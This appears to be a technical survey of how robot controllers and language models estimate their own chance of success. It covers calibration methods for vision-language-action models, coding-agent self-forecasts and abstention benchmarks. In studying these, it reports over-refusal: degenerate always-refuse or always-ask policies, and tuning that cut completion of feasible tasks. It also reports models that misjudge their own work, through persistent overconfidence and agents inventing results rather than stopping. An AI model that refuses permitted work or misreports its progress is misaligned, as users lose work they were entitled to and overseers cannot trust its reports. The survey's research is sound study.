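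Some of this gain may come from the length of the attempts. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so failed attempts usually last longer, and a longer attempt tends to have a higher maximum value. To guard against this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues cut every attempt to the length of the shortest one for that task before they calculate AUROC. Tang and colleagues, however, score whole attempts.

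Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the chance of success at every step, from the action probabilities or from the VLA's internal features. The usual training method labels every step with the final outcome, so a good grasp counts as a failure if the robot drops the object ten seconds later. Their method, temporal-difference calibration, uses the network's own next prediction as the target for each step, and the real outcome only for the last one. If *f*ₜ is the prediction at step *t* of an attempt with *T* steps, the training minimises

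Σ (*f*ₜ − *f*ₜ₊₁)² + (*f*ᴛ − *y*)²,

with the sum running over all steps before the last. Suppose three grasps in four lead to a situation that the network rates at 0.9, and the fourth leads to one rated at 0.1. The estimate just after the grasp then settles at 0.7. The paper proves that the prediction with the best possible Brier score at each step is what reinforcement learning calls the value function, the expected final result given everything observed so far.

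The researchers tested the network on tasks it had not been trained on. On a physical WidowX arm, with only OpenVLA's action probabilities as input, the network's Brier score was 0.344 with the usual labels and 0.192 with the temporal-difference method. A constant forecast at the overall success rate would have scored about 0.248. On a physical Franka arm running a different VLA, the scores were 0.243 and 0.228, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast. Action probabilities can therefore contain information about success, though extracting it requires outcome data, and those from the Franka arm contained little.

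### VLAConf, for models without action probabilities

Many current VLAs, including π0 and π0.5, use flow matching. These models start with random numbers and adjust them in several passes until they form a short sequence of smooth movements. They don't assign probabilities to a list of options, so Zollo and Zemel's method has no probabilities to average.

Huang and colleagues' method, VLAConf, uses the model's internal features instead. The VLA's own parameters don't change. At each step, VLAConf averages the features for the image and for the instruction, combines them with the robot's readings of its own position and gripper, and compresses everything into one description of the situation.

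A second network then estimates how familiar that situation is. For training, each moment in the successful demonstrations gets 64 random labels, each +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict them from the description. The labels are meaningless, so the network can only memorise them. If a situation occurs once, the network can reproduce its labels exactly, and the mean square of its outputs is 1. If it occurs *n* times with new random labels each time, the best prediction is the average label, which has an expected square of 1/*n*, or 0.25 for four occurrences and 0.01 for a hundred. The output therefore shrinks as a situation becomes more familiar.

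This derivation only covers situations that occur in the demonstrations. In other situations, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and nothing in the training forces it to be large.

The network also takes the step number as an input, because the same situation can be normal at one stage of the task and a sign of trouble at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp but not after a lift. The step number only approximates the stage, and it could be less accurate in a building where the robot has to move more slowly and so reaches each stage at a later step.

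Finally, VLAConf combines the outputs so far into one unfamiliarity score *u*, either their mean or their maximum, and converts it into a probability with a form of Platt scaling:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(α*u* − β)), with α at least 0.

With α = 4 and β = 3, for instance, *u* = 0.05 gives a confidence of 94% and *u* = 1 gives 27%. Fitting α and β requires attempts with known outcomes, including failures. For π0.5, Huang and colleagues used 50 attempts per suite. The model succeeded in 90% to 92% of attempts, so only four or five of every 50 failed.

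Their main comparison averages the results over three standard LIBERO suites:

| Controller and method | Brier before moving | Brier halfway | ECE halfway | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, averaged action probabilities | 0.222 | 0.176 | 0.092 | 65 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT, prompt ensemble | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.028 | 713 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf without step number | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.066 | 65 ms |
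| OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 65 ms |
| π0.5, VLAConf without step number | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 164 ms |
| π0.5, VLAConf | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 165 ms |

Always forecasting each suite's success rate would have scored about 0.163 for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and 0.079 for π0.5. So VLAConf was about as good as a constant forecast before the robot moved, and became better during the attempt.

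A second comparison, for π0.5 at the halfway point, adds AUROC:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the same kind of features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, another familiarity score | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four, but by far the best ranking.

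The halfway results may overstate how well the estimates predict success, however, because the halfway point of a successful attempt depends on when it succeeded. A failed attempt has no moment of success, and if its halfway point is instead half the time limit, that point will usually come later. With a limit of 300 steps, for example, an attempt that succeeds at step 120 would be scored at step 60 and a failed one at step 150. The step number would then partly reveal the outcome. Consistent with this, adding the step number on one suite improved OpenVLA-OFT's halfway Brier score from 0.097 to 0.007, which is close to perfect prediction. Scoring every attempt at the same fixed step would show whether this explains the results.

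In the 151 physical attempts, VLAConf's ECE was 0.101 for the cup, 0.053 for the duck and 0.158 for the towel. Its Brier score and negative log-likelihood were both worse than a constant forecast's on each task. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.236 for the cup, against 0.168 for the constant forecast, 0.489 against 0.484 for the duck, and 0.741 against 0.693 for the towel.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the confidence estimate could be used to decide when to call for help. In 300 simulated attempts, low confidence triggered one short handover to a more capable controller. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. With help in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest, it succeeded in 94.7%, or 18 more attempts out of 300. Helping in a random 9% of attempts gave a success rate of 89.7%. Using DeepSVDD to choose 10% gave 93.0%, which is too close to VLAConf's result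 to tell which method is better. Helping more often didn't add to the gain. When VLAConf triggered help in 30% of attempts, the success rate was 92.0%, lower than the 94.0% from handing over at a fixed time in 27% of attempts.

The authors call this analysis retrospective. They ranked complete recordings of the attempts by each one's highest risk score and chose the riskiest 10%. A robot at work can't do this, because it has to decide during an attempt without knowing how risky the later ones will look.

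### When familiar doesn't mean likely to succeed

As Huang and colleagues state, VLAConf assumes that among situations at the same stage of the same task, those closer to the successful demonstrations are more likely to end in success. This is reasonable for a model trained to copy those demonstrations, but the assumption can fail in several ways, some of which are more likely in an unfamiliar building.

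A situation can look familiar but be physically different, such as a wet floor that looks dry. On such a floor, VLAConf's score can only change after the robot slips, when its camera images or position readings differ from those in the demonstrations.

A situation can also look unfamiliar and be harmless. A new tablecloth changes the image but may not affect how the robot should grasp an object. A robot that reported low confidence in every newly decorated room would ask for help it didn't need. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity measures can wrongly flag the varied scenes a general-purpose robot meets as anomalies, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues say such measures may be too restrictive for these robots.

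Some tasks are familiar to the robot but still hard. The demonstrations contain only successes, so they show what a good attempt looks like but not how often the robot fails from the same position. The robot may have trained on many examples of a half-folded towel and still drop the corner half the time. The correction can lower the average confidence for such a task, but it can't identify the failing attempts if they look like the successful ones.

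The result also depends heavily on how familiarity is measured. DeepSVDD also learns from successful demonstrations, but its AUROC was only 0.571. Logistic regression, which learns directly from outcomes, reached 0.731 with the 50 labelled attempts per suite.

If the strange-looking hallways in a new building are the easy ones, contrary to the premise, recalibration can't repair the score. Because α can't be negative, the best available fit is α = 0, which gives every attempt the same confidence.

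### Training the controller's own confidence

The methods so far leave the VLA as it is. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changes the VLA itself, so that its action probabilities are higher in attempts that succeed. The method pairs a moment from a successful attempt with one from a failed attempt at the same task, after about the same fraction of each attempt's length. If *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ are the average action probabilities at the two moments, the training penalty is

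[max(0, 0.2 − *c*⁺ + *c*⁻)]².

The penalty is zero once the successful attempt's confidence is at least 0.2 higher than the other attempt's. If the two values are 0.80 and 0.75, the difference is 0.15 too small, so the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. Training adjusts a small set of parameters added to OpenVLA and leaves the original ones fixed.

Godwin used LIBERO's ten long tasks, with 350 starting configurations for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test. AUROC, averaged over steps 130 and 260 of the attempt, rose from 0.449 to 0.733 when the confidence score was the lowest of the seven probabilities, and reached 0.739 when it was their mean. Because the score was taken at these fixed steps, the robot could compute it while working.

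But the training also changed how the robot moved. The original model succeeded in 58 of the 100 test configurations, and three retrained versions succeeded in 58, 54 and 53. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but Godwin points out that changing action probabilities can change which action ranks highest. A simple linear predictor, trained on outcomes and attached to the unchanged model, reached an AUROC of 0.644. The retrained model scored 0.096 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.011 to 0.202, so the test doesn't establish that retraining the controller is better. On the 50 configurations used for choosing settings, the linear predictor scored higher, with 0.703 against 0.630 for the retrained model.

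CalVLA trains and tests only the ranking of confidence scores, so a confidence of 80% from the retrained model doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. Godwin didn't test calibration, and didn't test the model under changed conditions or on physical robots.

### Labelled attempts from the new environment

Huang and colleagues do report results under changed conditions, using LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, two versions of the benchmark with altered objects, positions, cameras, lighting and more. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to about 50% and 34% respectively, yet VLAConf's halfway ECE was only about 0.03 on both. They conclude that the method's main advantage persists under distribution shift.

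But the Platt correction for each altered suite was fitted on labelled attempts from that same suite, so the results don't show whether a robot's confidence would be accurate when it first enters a new environment, before any attempts there have been labelled.

The scores from before the first movement show how much the correction may be contributing. VLAConf's average Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT was 0.166 on LIBERO-Pro and 0.173 on LIBERO-Plus. Always forecasting the success rate for each kind of change would have scored 0.167 and 0.173. With altered cameras, the model succeeded in only 3.2% of attempts, and VLAConf's ECE was 0.002. Using the model's 78% success rate from the standard suites as the forecast there would have been overconfident by 75 percentage points. The missing experiment is to fit the correction on the standard suites, apply it unchanged to the altered ones, and score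 the result.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own method. They trained the network on OpenVLA's attempts in the LIBERO simulator and applied it, without new labels, to OpenVLA's attempts on the physical WidowX arm. AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, and the Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time. A network trained on other WidowX tasks had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192. The robot, cameras and tasks all changed at once, so this is a more severe test than moving one robot between two kitchens. But the authors conclude more generally that their predictor carries over to new tasks within an environment and not to new environments.

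The number of labelled attempts varies widely between methods:

| Method | Attempts with known outcomes | Source of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Action-wise Platt scaling | 100 | The simulated suite used for the test |
| VLAConf's correction for π0.5 | 50 per suite | The simulated suite used for the test |
| Temporal-difference network, physical arms | 250 (WidowX), 450 (Franka) | Other tasks on the same arm |
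| CalVLA | 350 | The ten simulated tasks used for the test |

Fifty attempts in a new building might take a day and would be enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points either way, so a large drop would be detectable. They would provide much weaker evidence about which attempts will fail, because that requires enough failures, not just enough attempts. Failures on a physical robot can also cause damage. Godwin suggests using recorded attempts that an operator supervised, simulated failures checked against real observations, and physical trials with cautious rules for stopping.

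The labelled attempts also have to cover the conditions the robot will work in. If staff collect all 50 on dry floors, the correction will be wrong on wet floors.

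## Asking a language model what it can do

An evaluator can get a confidence estimate from a frontier language model by asking for one, without training the model further or accessing its internal features. Researchers have mostly checked these estimates on programming tasks, where automatic tests show whether an attempt succeeded.

### Getting a number before the attempt

The question has to name the right event. One robot-planning prompt, in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), has a model choose an action in an office kitchen and then asks how confident it is in that action. Like a VLA's action probabilities, that number concerns the choice of action, not the outcome of the attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines a more useful target:

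*c*ₜ ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ),

where *Y* = 1 means that the whole attempt succeeds and *h*ₜ is everything the model has received and done up to step *t*. Before a physical attempt, *h* would contain only the instruction, the first camera images and whatever the model knows about the robot.

The model also has to answer before it does the work. A rating given after the model has written a program is a judgement of finished work, which draws on different evidence and serves a different decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used a prompt that told the model not to solve the problem and to reply only with a percentage. The prompt also said that the model might have to solve the problem later, and that failure would then have very serious consequences. The model was asked to solve the problem in a separate conversation. Some models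 reason at length before they reply and could have written the whole program in that hidden reasoning, so Barkan, Black and Sourbut set their reasoning allowance to zero. The resulting percentages are forecasts that the models made without reasoning first.

An evaluator doesn't need to limit how long a model plans a physical task, because planning how to carry a glass down a hallway doesn't move the glass. The evaluator only has to withhold access to the commands that move the robot and decide which images and records the model can see.

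### Coding tasks, contracts and long repairs

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC, a measure of this ranking ability, than several Llama and GPT models. The other two families showed no trend with capability.

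In the second experiment, each model could learn from its failures. It played a contractor and was offered nine programming tasks in a row. For each task, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned one dollar, an incorrect one cost one dollar, and the model learned the result before the next offer. The tasks were drawn from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. The 512 (2⁹) sequences covered every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all offers were unsolvable. Accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, as would declining every offer. Accepting only the solvable tasks and completing them correctly would earn an average of $4.50 per sequence.

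At the ninth offer, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, despite instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the contracts, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

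The ranking improved only slightly, so these gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. Suppose a model gives itself a 95% chance of success on 50 contracts, of which it can solve 35, and an 80% chance on another 50, of which it can solve 15. It earns nothing if it accepts all 100, but 35 − 15 = $20 if it accepts only those at 95%, even though its estimates are just as wrong.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions followed from the stated probabilities. They grouped the offers by the model's profit so far, *w*, and found the confidence threshold *p* that best separated accepted from declined offers in each group. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, a rational agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

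*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value the agent places on each level of profit. If the threshold at zero profit were 80%, for example, then setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 would give *u*(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar would matter four times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated value rose with profit and showed an aversion to risk. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the models lost money because those probabilities were too high.

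That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The model wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it could have made them match without basing one on the other. A threshold above 50% also doesn't necessarily mean the model is averse to risk, since a model that treated its own percentages as too high would make the same choices.

The third experiment used 500 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, minus one excluded for technical reasons. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. This experiment let reasoning models think at length, because they could not complete a repair by thinking alone. Their estimates were no better than those of the other models, and in some cases were worse.

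The models' estimates didn't generally improve as they worked through the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, as they quickly gained confidence on the repairs they would complete. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the failures too. The ranking was significantly better after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models.

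### Forecasts, reviews and a search for bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts with reviews of finished work on 100 harder code repairs, using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, one copy made the repair and three others estimated its chance of success. The first made its estimate beforehand and could read the code but not change or run it. The second reviewed the finished repair. The third also reviewed the finished repair, but was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which the paper calls adversarial prompting.

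| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the repair | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

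In the paper's best-known result, Gemini 3 Pro put its success rate at 77% when the actual rate was 22%. That estimate came from an ordinary review of finished work. Its forecasts were even less accurate, and because they averaged 99%, they could hardly differ from one task to another.

For all three models, forecasts ranked the repairs slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewer had more information. With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, the forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the model might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer judged the repair's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the repair failed.

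Searching for bugs lowered every model's average estimate, but that doesn't necessarily make the estimates more informative. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 on failed ones, so the search barely helped separate the two. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search. The other two models' estimates fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 versus 8 for Claude Opus 4.5), which suggests that the search found real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

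Even with adversarial prompting, the three models' forecasts had Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 they would have scored by always forecasting their own actual success rates. Asking all three models for a forecast did not guard against error either. In 87% of cases they agreed on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct.

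Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each repair. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate. The fall was about as large for successful repairs as for failed ones, so a supervisor who stopped the work when confidence dropped would have stopped good repairs too. Barkan and colleagues saw confidence rise in the Claude Sonnet models. Their models rated their own progress while working, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had another copy of the model read a partial record. This difference could explain the opposite trends, as could differences in the models and tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that confidence will fall as a robot gets into trouble.

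### Whether newer models do better

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports the newest comparable test. It covers GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, then attempted each of 189 command-line tasks 32 times. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on the other, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

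GLM-5.2's gap is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points in Kaddour and colleagues' forecasts, but a model that usually succeeds can't overestimate its success rate by as much. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's average forecast implied a failure rate of about 14%, and it failed 27% of the time. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts implied 30%, and it failed 65% of the time. Both implied rates were about half the true ones, so the smaller gap may reflect easier tasks rather than better self-knowledge.

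*Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar overconfidence in August. Halfway through long tasks, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. A search found no comparable tests of the GPT-6 models or the latest Claude models, so there is no direct evidence on whether the strongest models of late 2026 forecast their own success better.

### Instructions a robot cannot carry out

Some instructions cannot be carried out, and the right response is to refuse or ask. For *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues built 6,069 such instructions from 1,250 still images in five robotics datasets. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each image, with their sizes, states and positions, and name some everyday objects that were absent. They then used fixed rules to find problems in the list and templates to turn each problem into an instruction.

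For missing capability, the rules selected objects that must be judged with a sense the robot lacks. The imagined robot has only a camera and a gripper, so it can't tell whether an orange smells bad. For physical impossibility, the rules paired an object with a container too small for it, such as a keyboard with a cup. For missing information, they selected an absent object, or one of several similar objects with nothing to show which one the person meant. Other instructions were contradictory, depended on personal taste, or specified a task that was already done.

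The models had to say what they would do as the robot. Another model, which agreed with human judges on 97.5% of a 200-item sample, classified each reply as acting or abstaining. The table shows how often each model abstained:

| Model | All instructions | Absent object | Ambiguous object | Missing capability | Physically impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
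| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 17.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 19.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.5% | 10.0% |

Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google built for robot planning, did worse than the company's general-purpose model. More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning and 9.8% with the most reasoning. When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it most often picked one of several possible objects without asking. In other cases, it planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something the robot had no sensor to detect.

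These rates depend heavily on the prompt, which told the model to respond as a robot attempting the task and didn't mention refusal. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that allowed abstaining, the rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, on a sample of 1,000 instructions. The models may have recognised many of the problems without the policy but attempted the tasks because the prompt seemed to require it, or the policy may have made them refuse more instructions of every kind. The results can't distinguish these explanations because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstaining.

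The physical cases are also the smallest part of the benchmark. They make up only 50 of the 6,069 instructions, and all are based on visible size. None depends on a hidden property, such as whether a drawer is jammed. *HELP* (2025) describes a household planner whose feasibility check was right 77% of the time. The check correctly rejected a request to write Python code, which is clearly not the robot's job, but accepted a request to fold laundry, although the robot could only pick things up.

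### Removing a tool or hiding the obstacle

Software tests can make a task impossible more reliably than an image can. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models complete tasks with a fixed set of software tools. They then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, which produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. Human checkers confirmed that 94.7% of a sample were. The prompt told each model to check first whether the task was feasible and to stop if a tool was missing. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5.5 did best but still went ahead on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B did worst and went ahead on 73.9%.

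The robot equivalent would be to remove the gripper and list the remaining equipment. A model could discover that the gripper is missing by reading the list. But in an unfamiliar building, the robot may only discover an obstacle, such as a locked door, after it starts the task.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) included obstacles of this kind in some of its blocked command-line and retail-service tasks. The agent, GPT-5.5, was right to begin these tasks but had to stop when it found the obstacle. After the researchers tuned the agent's prompts and control software to reward both correct stopping and completed work, it stopped correctly on 44% of the hidden obstacles in the command-line tasks and 24% in the retail tasks. For obstacles visible from the start, the rates were 65% to 97% in the command-line tasks and 67% to 68% in the retail tasks. On 11 new retail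 tasks with hidden obstacles, the agent never stopped correctly, with or without tuning. The samples are small, with only nine hidden obstacles in the command-line set.

Recognising an obstacle didn't ensure that the agent stopped. In a baseline run on 64 blocked command-line tasks, it identified the obstacle in 54 but met the full standard in only 26. That standard required it to stop, give the correct reason and not invent a result. When Chen and colleagues asked separately for the probability that a task was feasible, the answers distinguished feasible from blocked tasks well on the command line (AUROC 0.89) but less well in retail (0.63). The probability that a task can be done at all may differ from the agent's own chance of success. For a robot that drops half the glasses it carries, a correct answer could be near 100% for feasibility and 50% for success.

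### Counting wrongful refusals

A robot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of impossible tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of software tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other. The main score counts a pair only if the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always refuses or always accepts gets half the individual decisions right but no pairs. An agent that decides by coin toss gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

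Cheng and colleagues also report a combined score, the share of all tasks on which the model either stopped correctly or completed a feasible task. On their hardest dataset, with 165 feasible and 107 impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 had the best score of the nine models, 37.1%. A model that refused every task would have scored 39.3% (107 of 272). The models scored lower than this partly because they failed most of the feasible tasks they attempted, so the score mixes skill at doing tasks with judgement about which tasks are possible. An evaluator should therefore also report the share of impossible tasks the robot accepts and the share of feasible ones it refuses.

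Improvements also need to be tested on both feasible and impossible tasks. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, having one model plan and another act reduced wrongful acceptance to as little as 2.6%, but they tested these pairs only on impossible tasks. When Chen and colleagues tuned their agent only to stop correctly, its score on blocked tasks in a new retail setting stayed at 25%, while the share of feasible tasks it completed there fell from 59% to 28%.

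*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) weights errors unequally, with a penalty of 3 for attempting an impossible instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking an unnecessary question about either. If half the instructions are clear and half are impossible, the average penalty per instruction is 1.5 for always attempting, 2 for always refusing and 1 for always asking. A robot that always asks would therefore have the lowest penalty of the three, although its questions would reveal nothing about what it can do. Derner observed nearly the same behavior with two of six model configurations, where the system never carried out a clear instruction when its decision rule used only ten repeated answers from the model.

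### The missing physical test

A search found no studies that asked a frontier model to estimate its chance of success before a physical attempt. Du and colleagues note that tests of these models as robot controllers record success or partial progress. *iAm.md* (2026) has a similar aim. It gives a model a map of objects in an unknown setting and a written description of the robot, including any gaps in that description, and has the model assess the robot's skills before it acts.

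Researchers have tested other kinds of predictor in physical trials, as Huang and colleagues did with a trained scorer. In *Grounded in Contact* (2026), a learned model of a robot's skills predicted success on 12 of 15 picks, and 7 succeeded. The planner chose those picks using the model's predictions. This method favours actions that the model wrongly rates as good. A language model that chooses its own plan and then rates it could have the same problem.

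The coding results are a reason to expect models to be overconfident when controlling robots too, but they don't show by how much. A programming task's description and code contain most of what makes it hard, whereas a camera image may not show a glass's weight or a floor's friction. A model might also state lower probabilities of success because it has learned that robots often fail, and it could even be underconfident.

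To measure this, an evaluator could give the model the instruction, the success criterion, the current camera images, a description of the robot and the limit on actions, then ask for its chance of success as a percentage. The model may reason freely before answering but can't move anything. The software records the forecast, and a fresh copy of the model controls the robot without seeing it, so the forecast can't influence the attempt. As in the earlier test plan, the robot still attempts tasks with low forecasts if they are safe, and the judge doesn't see the forecasts.

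The tasks need a success rate well away from 0% and 100%. If every attempt fails, the test can measure overconfidence but not discrimination, which is whether the model gives higher estimates to tasks it is more likely to complete. Suitable tasks can be hard to find. On the easier set of Aggarwal and Welleck's simulated tasks, no model succeeded in more than 20% of tasks with a robot that both moves around and handles objects. Some tasks should also have an impossible version that looks the same, such as a jar with its lid glued on. The model can't tell the two versions apart from the first image, but it should lower its estimate once the lid fails to turn.

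The evaluator would run 100 different scenes in the laboratory and 100 in a building new to the robot, with the same tasks and prompt. Suppose the average forecast is 80% in both places, and the robot succeeds in 65 attempts in the laboratory and 40 in the new building. The model would then be overconfident by 15 points in the laboratory and 40 in the new building. The 25-point increase, with an uncertainty of about ±13, would show how much less reliable the forecasts became in that building. Repeating the test in more buildings would show whether the increase is typical. The evaluator could also give the model the results of its first ten attempts in the new building before asking for more forecasts, as in the contract experiment, to test whether it learns from local failures.

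## Checking whether a field robot's assumptions still hold

When a field robot plans with explicit maps and motion models, its designers can list what the software assumes, such as a level camera or a floor that gives the wheels grip. The robot can then check which of these assumptions hold in a new building and adjust its estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Learned controllers have no such list, so failure detectors for them often use the model's internal state instead.

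### From assumptions to a forecast

Gautam, Whiting and colleagues turned this idea into a method called assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Cao, Gautam and colleagues then extended it to a physical robot arm in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. The main example is a simulated robot that must drive through a maze to its charger before a deadline, using an overhead camera.

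The designers start by listing what each part of the software assumes. The mapper, which turns camera images into a map, assumes the image has little noise and every obstacle is visible. The planner assumes that nothing else moves and that all open floor is equally easy to drive on, which is false if there is a wet patch. The controller assumes the robot drives straight and at the expected speed.

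Next, the designers write a checker for each assumption, a short program that tests it against recent sensor readings. The robot can check its camera image before it moves, but it has to drive before it can check whether it drives straight. Single readings are noisy, so the robot blends each new result (weight 0.7) with the running value (weight 0.3). If a checker's output changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, its running value rises to 0.70, then 0.91, then 0.97. Because designers can overlook an assumption, they also write progress checkers, which measure how the task is going, for example by average speed or distance covered.

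The robot then learns from past attempts how much each pattern of violations matters. At any time *t* in a past attempt, the planner had an estimate *R* of the time remaining if every assumption held. If the attempt ended at time *T*, the ratio

η = (*T* − *t*) / *R*

shows how much longer the rest took than planned. During a new attempt, the robot finds the past moments with the most similar checker values (15 of them in the maze experiment) and gives closer matches more weight. Each one yields a forecast of the total time, *t* + η*R*. The probability of success is the combined weight of the forecasts that meet the deadline.

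Suppose the robot with the glass has driven for 20 seconds, the planner expects another 30, and the deadline is 75 seconds. Three similar past moments have η values of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The forecast total times are therefore 50, 65 and 95 seconds, so the probability of arriving on time is 0.5 + 0.3 = 80%. This probability doesn't cover spills, which would need their own measure of performance.

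### Tests in mazes and on a table

Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera's noise or distortion and the wheels' speed or drift. Attempts with more detected violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The researchers trained the forecasts on two mazes and tested them on the other two, where they partly separated successes from failures even before the robot moved. The faults in testing came from the same ranges as in training, so the results are evidence about unfamiliar layouts but not unfamiliar faults.

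In the physical test, a Sawyer robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. Cao and colleagues used 30 attempts for training and 30 for testing. Each set had 10 attempts in normal conditions and 20 with altered camera settings, such as brightness or hue. The forecasts again separated successes from failures early. In a third experiment, a simulated robot in a grid maze could sense only the squares around it, and its forecasts took longer to become useful. A robot entering an unknown building is closer to this case than to the other two, where a camera showed the whole workspace from the start.

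Learning from past attempts also keeps the robot from lowering its forecast because of harmless violations. During one normal attempt with the arm, the room's lighting changed slightly and several checkers reported violations. The forecast of success stayed high because similar violations had occurred in successful training attempts, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through some attempts. When the maze robot's camera became noisy after 60 seconds, the forecast based on assumption checkers fell at once. A forecast based only on progress stayed high for much longer because the robot had done well until then.

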